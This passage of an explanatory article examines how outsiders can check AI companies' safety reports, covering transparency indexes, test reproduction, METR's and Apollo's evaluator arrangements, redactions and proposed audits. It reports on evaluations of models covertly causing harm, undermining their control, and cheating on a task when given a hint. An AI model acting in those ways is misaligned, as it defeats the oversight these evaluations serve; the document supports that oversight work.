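| Uncertainty | Single harmful requests | Partly met | Anthropic gives margins but not what kind they are |
| Results under other conditions | Single harmful requests | Met | Anthropic reports rates with and without claude.ai's instructions |

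This is a fairly good result, but it only concerns the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a test that is far too easy. Like Simula's method, the standard can't reveal a test that the company ran but left out of its report.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company share details that are too dangerous to publish with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer have to rely on the company alone.

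### What the two indexes reward

Two well-known indexes grade whole companies rather than single reports. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public documents, outside benchmark results and companies' survey answers. A panel of independent experts then uses this material to give each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than today's.

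Grades in the Future of Life Institute's index (2025) reflect both safety and disclosure, which are hard to separate. A company with good private tests can get a poor grade because the panel never sees them. The institute's survey fills some gaps, but it relies on the companies' own statements. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

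Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose. Researchers check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals the sources of its training data or the computing power it used, and award a point for each one it satisfies. A company could gain points by publishing bad safety results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers revised the indicators and added new companies between the two years, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

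The two indexes can help a customer decide how much benefit of the doubt to give a company when its report has gaps, but they can't show whether a new model is less safe than the last one.

### Repeating the tests

Outsiders usually can't check a violation rate by repeating the company's test, because the prompts are usually private. OpenAI's test on ordinary traffic uses its customers' conversations, which it could hardly share. Even when a benchmark is public, the company may have used a different version. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. For its o3 report, OpenAI made the questions open-ended, which made the test harder and more realistic but means that outsiders who run the public version aren't repeating OpenAI's test.

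Outsiders may also be unable to test a model under the same settings the company used. Anthropic did part of its biology testing on a version of Mythos 5.1 that never went on sale. Customers also can't switch off a company's filters, so it is difficult to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The company may also have retired the older model it used as a baseline. If the weights are open, outsiders can keep the old version and remove the filters, but they need hardware that can run the model.

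Outside checks can also be expensive. Mahajan and a co-author spent $6,000 on one biology benchmark. Ordinary content-policy tests are much cheaper to run, but they need many prompts. Anthropic reported a rise in violations from 2.9% to 5.3% for Mythos 5.1. An outsider would need about 1,050 separate prompts per model, similar in difficulty to Anthropic's, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of that size. Someone then has to grade the answers, and an account that sends a thousand harmful requests may be suspended.

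OpenAI and Anthropic avoided some of these problems in 2025 by testing each other's models with some of the usual outside safeguards relaxed. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can explore every useful idea for such tests. But the arrangement required both companies' consent, which a university or a customer can't expect to get.

Outsiders with only public access can still write useful new tests. For example, peralice needed no special access to test how a hint changed Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. If a company reports no regression and an independent set of prompts shows a large one, either the company's test missed something or the two tests measure different things, and both are worth knowing. For a business, a test built from its own users' requests, with its own instructions and all the filters on, may be better evidence than an exact copy of the AI company's test.

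### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outsiders get access to a model before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outside teams examined areas such as deception and offensive cybersecurity. These teams use their own methods, so errors in the company's grader don't affect their results. But a team that tests only the model can't tell whether the company's wider argument for releasing it is sound.

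METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed that wider argument for Anthropic several times. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic argued that the models were probably not very capable of doing harm covertly, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little damage, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misbehaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

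The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. That reassurance may not last, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker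 than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded partly by its own later tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This matters in a small survey, and a public reader would have had little chance of noticing it.

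The statement "METR agreed that the risk was low" is therefore true of both reviews, but it leaves out what METR thought of the evidence. A company that cites an outside reviewer should state whether the reviewer accepted its evidence as well as its conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with the evaluator METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's and publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

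OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe each organisation's terms in some detail.

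| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or control |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | Limited by agreed rules |
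| Company's power over the report | Can require some redactions, but has no veto | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

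The bar on internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its public report won't include any regression it finds there. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and could act on them. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

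In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that Altman's pledge remained unmet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was warning that OpenAI's limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to. If it hadn't been able to disclose the limits, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as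 mildly good news.

Even outside reviewers with much fuller access may be unable to publish their evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern but one that outsiders can't test.

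METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, and some useful discrepancies emerged. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain: Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Only someone who could compare the public and private versions could have found this discrepancy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

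Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The point about authority is the strongest, because METR can publish an embarrassing finding but can't stop a release. METR has repeatedly published criticism that a friendly reviewer could have left out, which is evidence of its independence. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and outsiders can't measure how much that affects its judgement.

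### The case for formal audits

Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that AI developers face less rigorous outside scrutiny than companies that make consumer products or publish financial accounts. They say greater openness alone can't solve this, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They propose audits in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against standards. They define four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

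Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is premature, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague for anyone to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult this is when the company controls the evidence.

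Cotra's objection is much weaker for an ordinary regression in content safety, because that claim is specific enough to audit now. An auditor could confirm that the company had used the prompts it named in advance, rerun both models, and regrade a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the auditor checked 300 random answers and agreed with every published grade, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the grades were wrong. The company wouldn't have to publish any prompts. These checks wouldn't show that the prompts were a good test of safety, so the auditor would also need to assess how the company chose them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but whether they cover ordinary violation rates will depend on what the auditors have to check.

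### One hour with one safety report

1. Spend ten minutes on the summary and the launch announcement. Write down every claim that the model is as safe as an earlier one, then search the full report for "regression", "lower", "slightly", "mixed" and "comparable".
2. Take the decline that matters most to you and spend fifteen minutes finding both models' failure rates, the number of prompts and the name of the baseline. If the rates and numbers are there, calculate the margin of error for the difference. If they aren't, treat the company's adjective as an opinion.
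3. Use ten minutes to find out which safeguards and instructions were active in that test. If you will use the model without them, look for the result without them.
4. Open the previous model's report for ten minutes and compare the lists of tests. Note any that have vanished or changed, and look for a reason.
5. Spend ten minutes on the outside evaluators. Find their own report, check whether they had the final model, and see what the company could redact. Read whether they accepted the evidence or only the conclusion.
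6. In the last five minutes, write to the company with the most important missing number, and choose twenty requests from your own work to try on both models before you switch.
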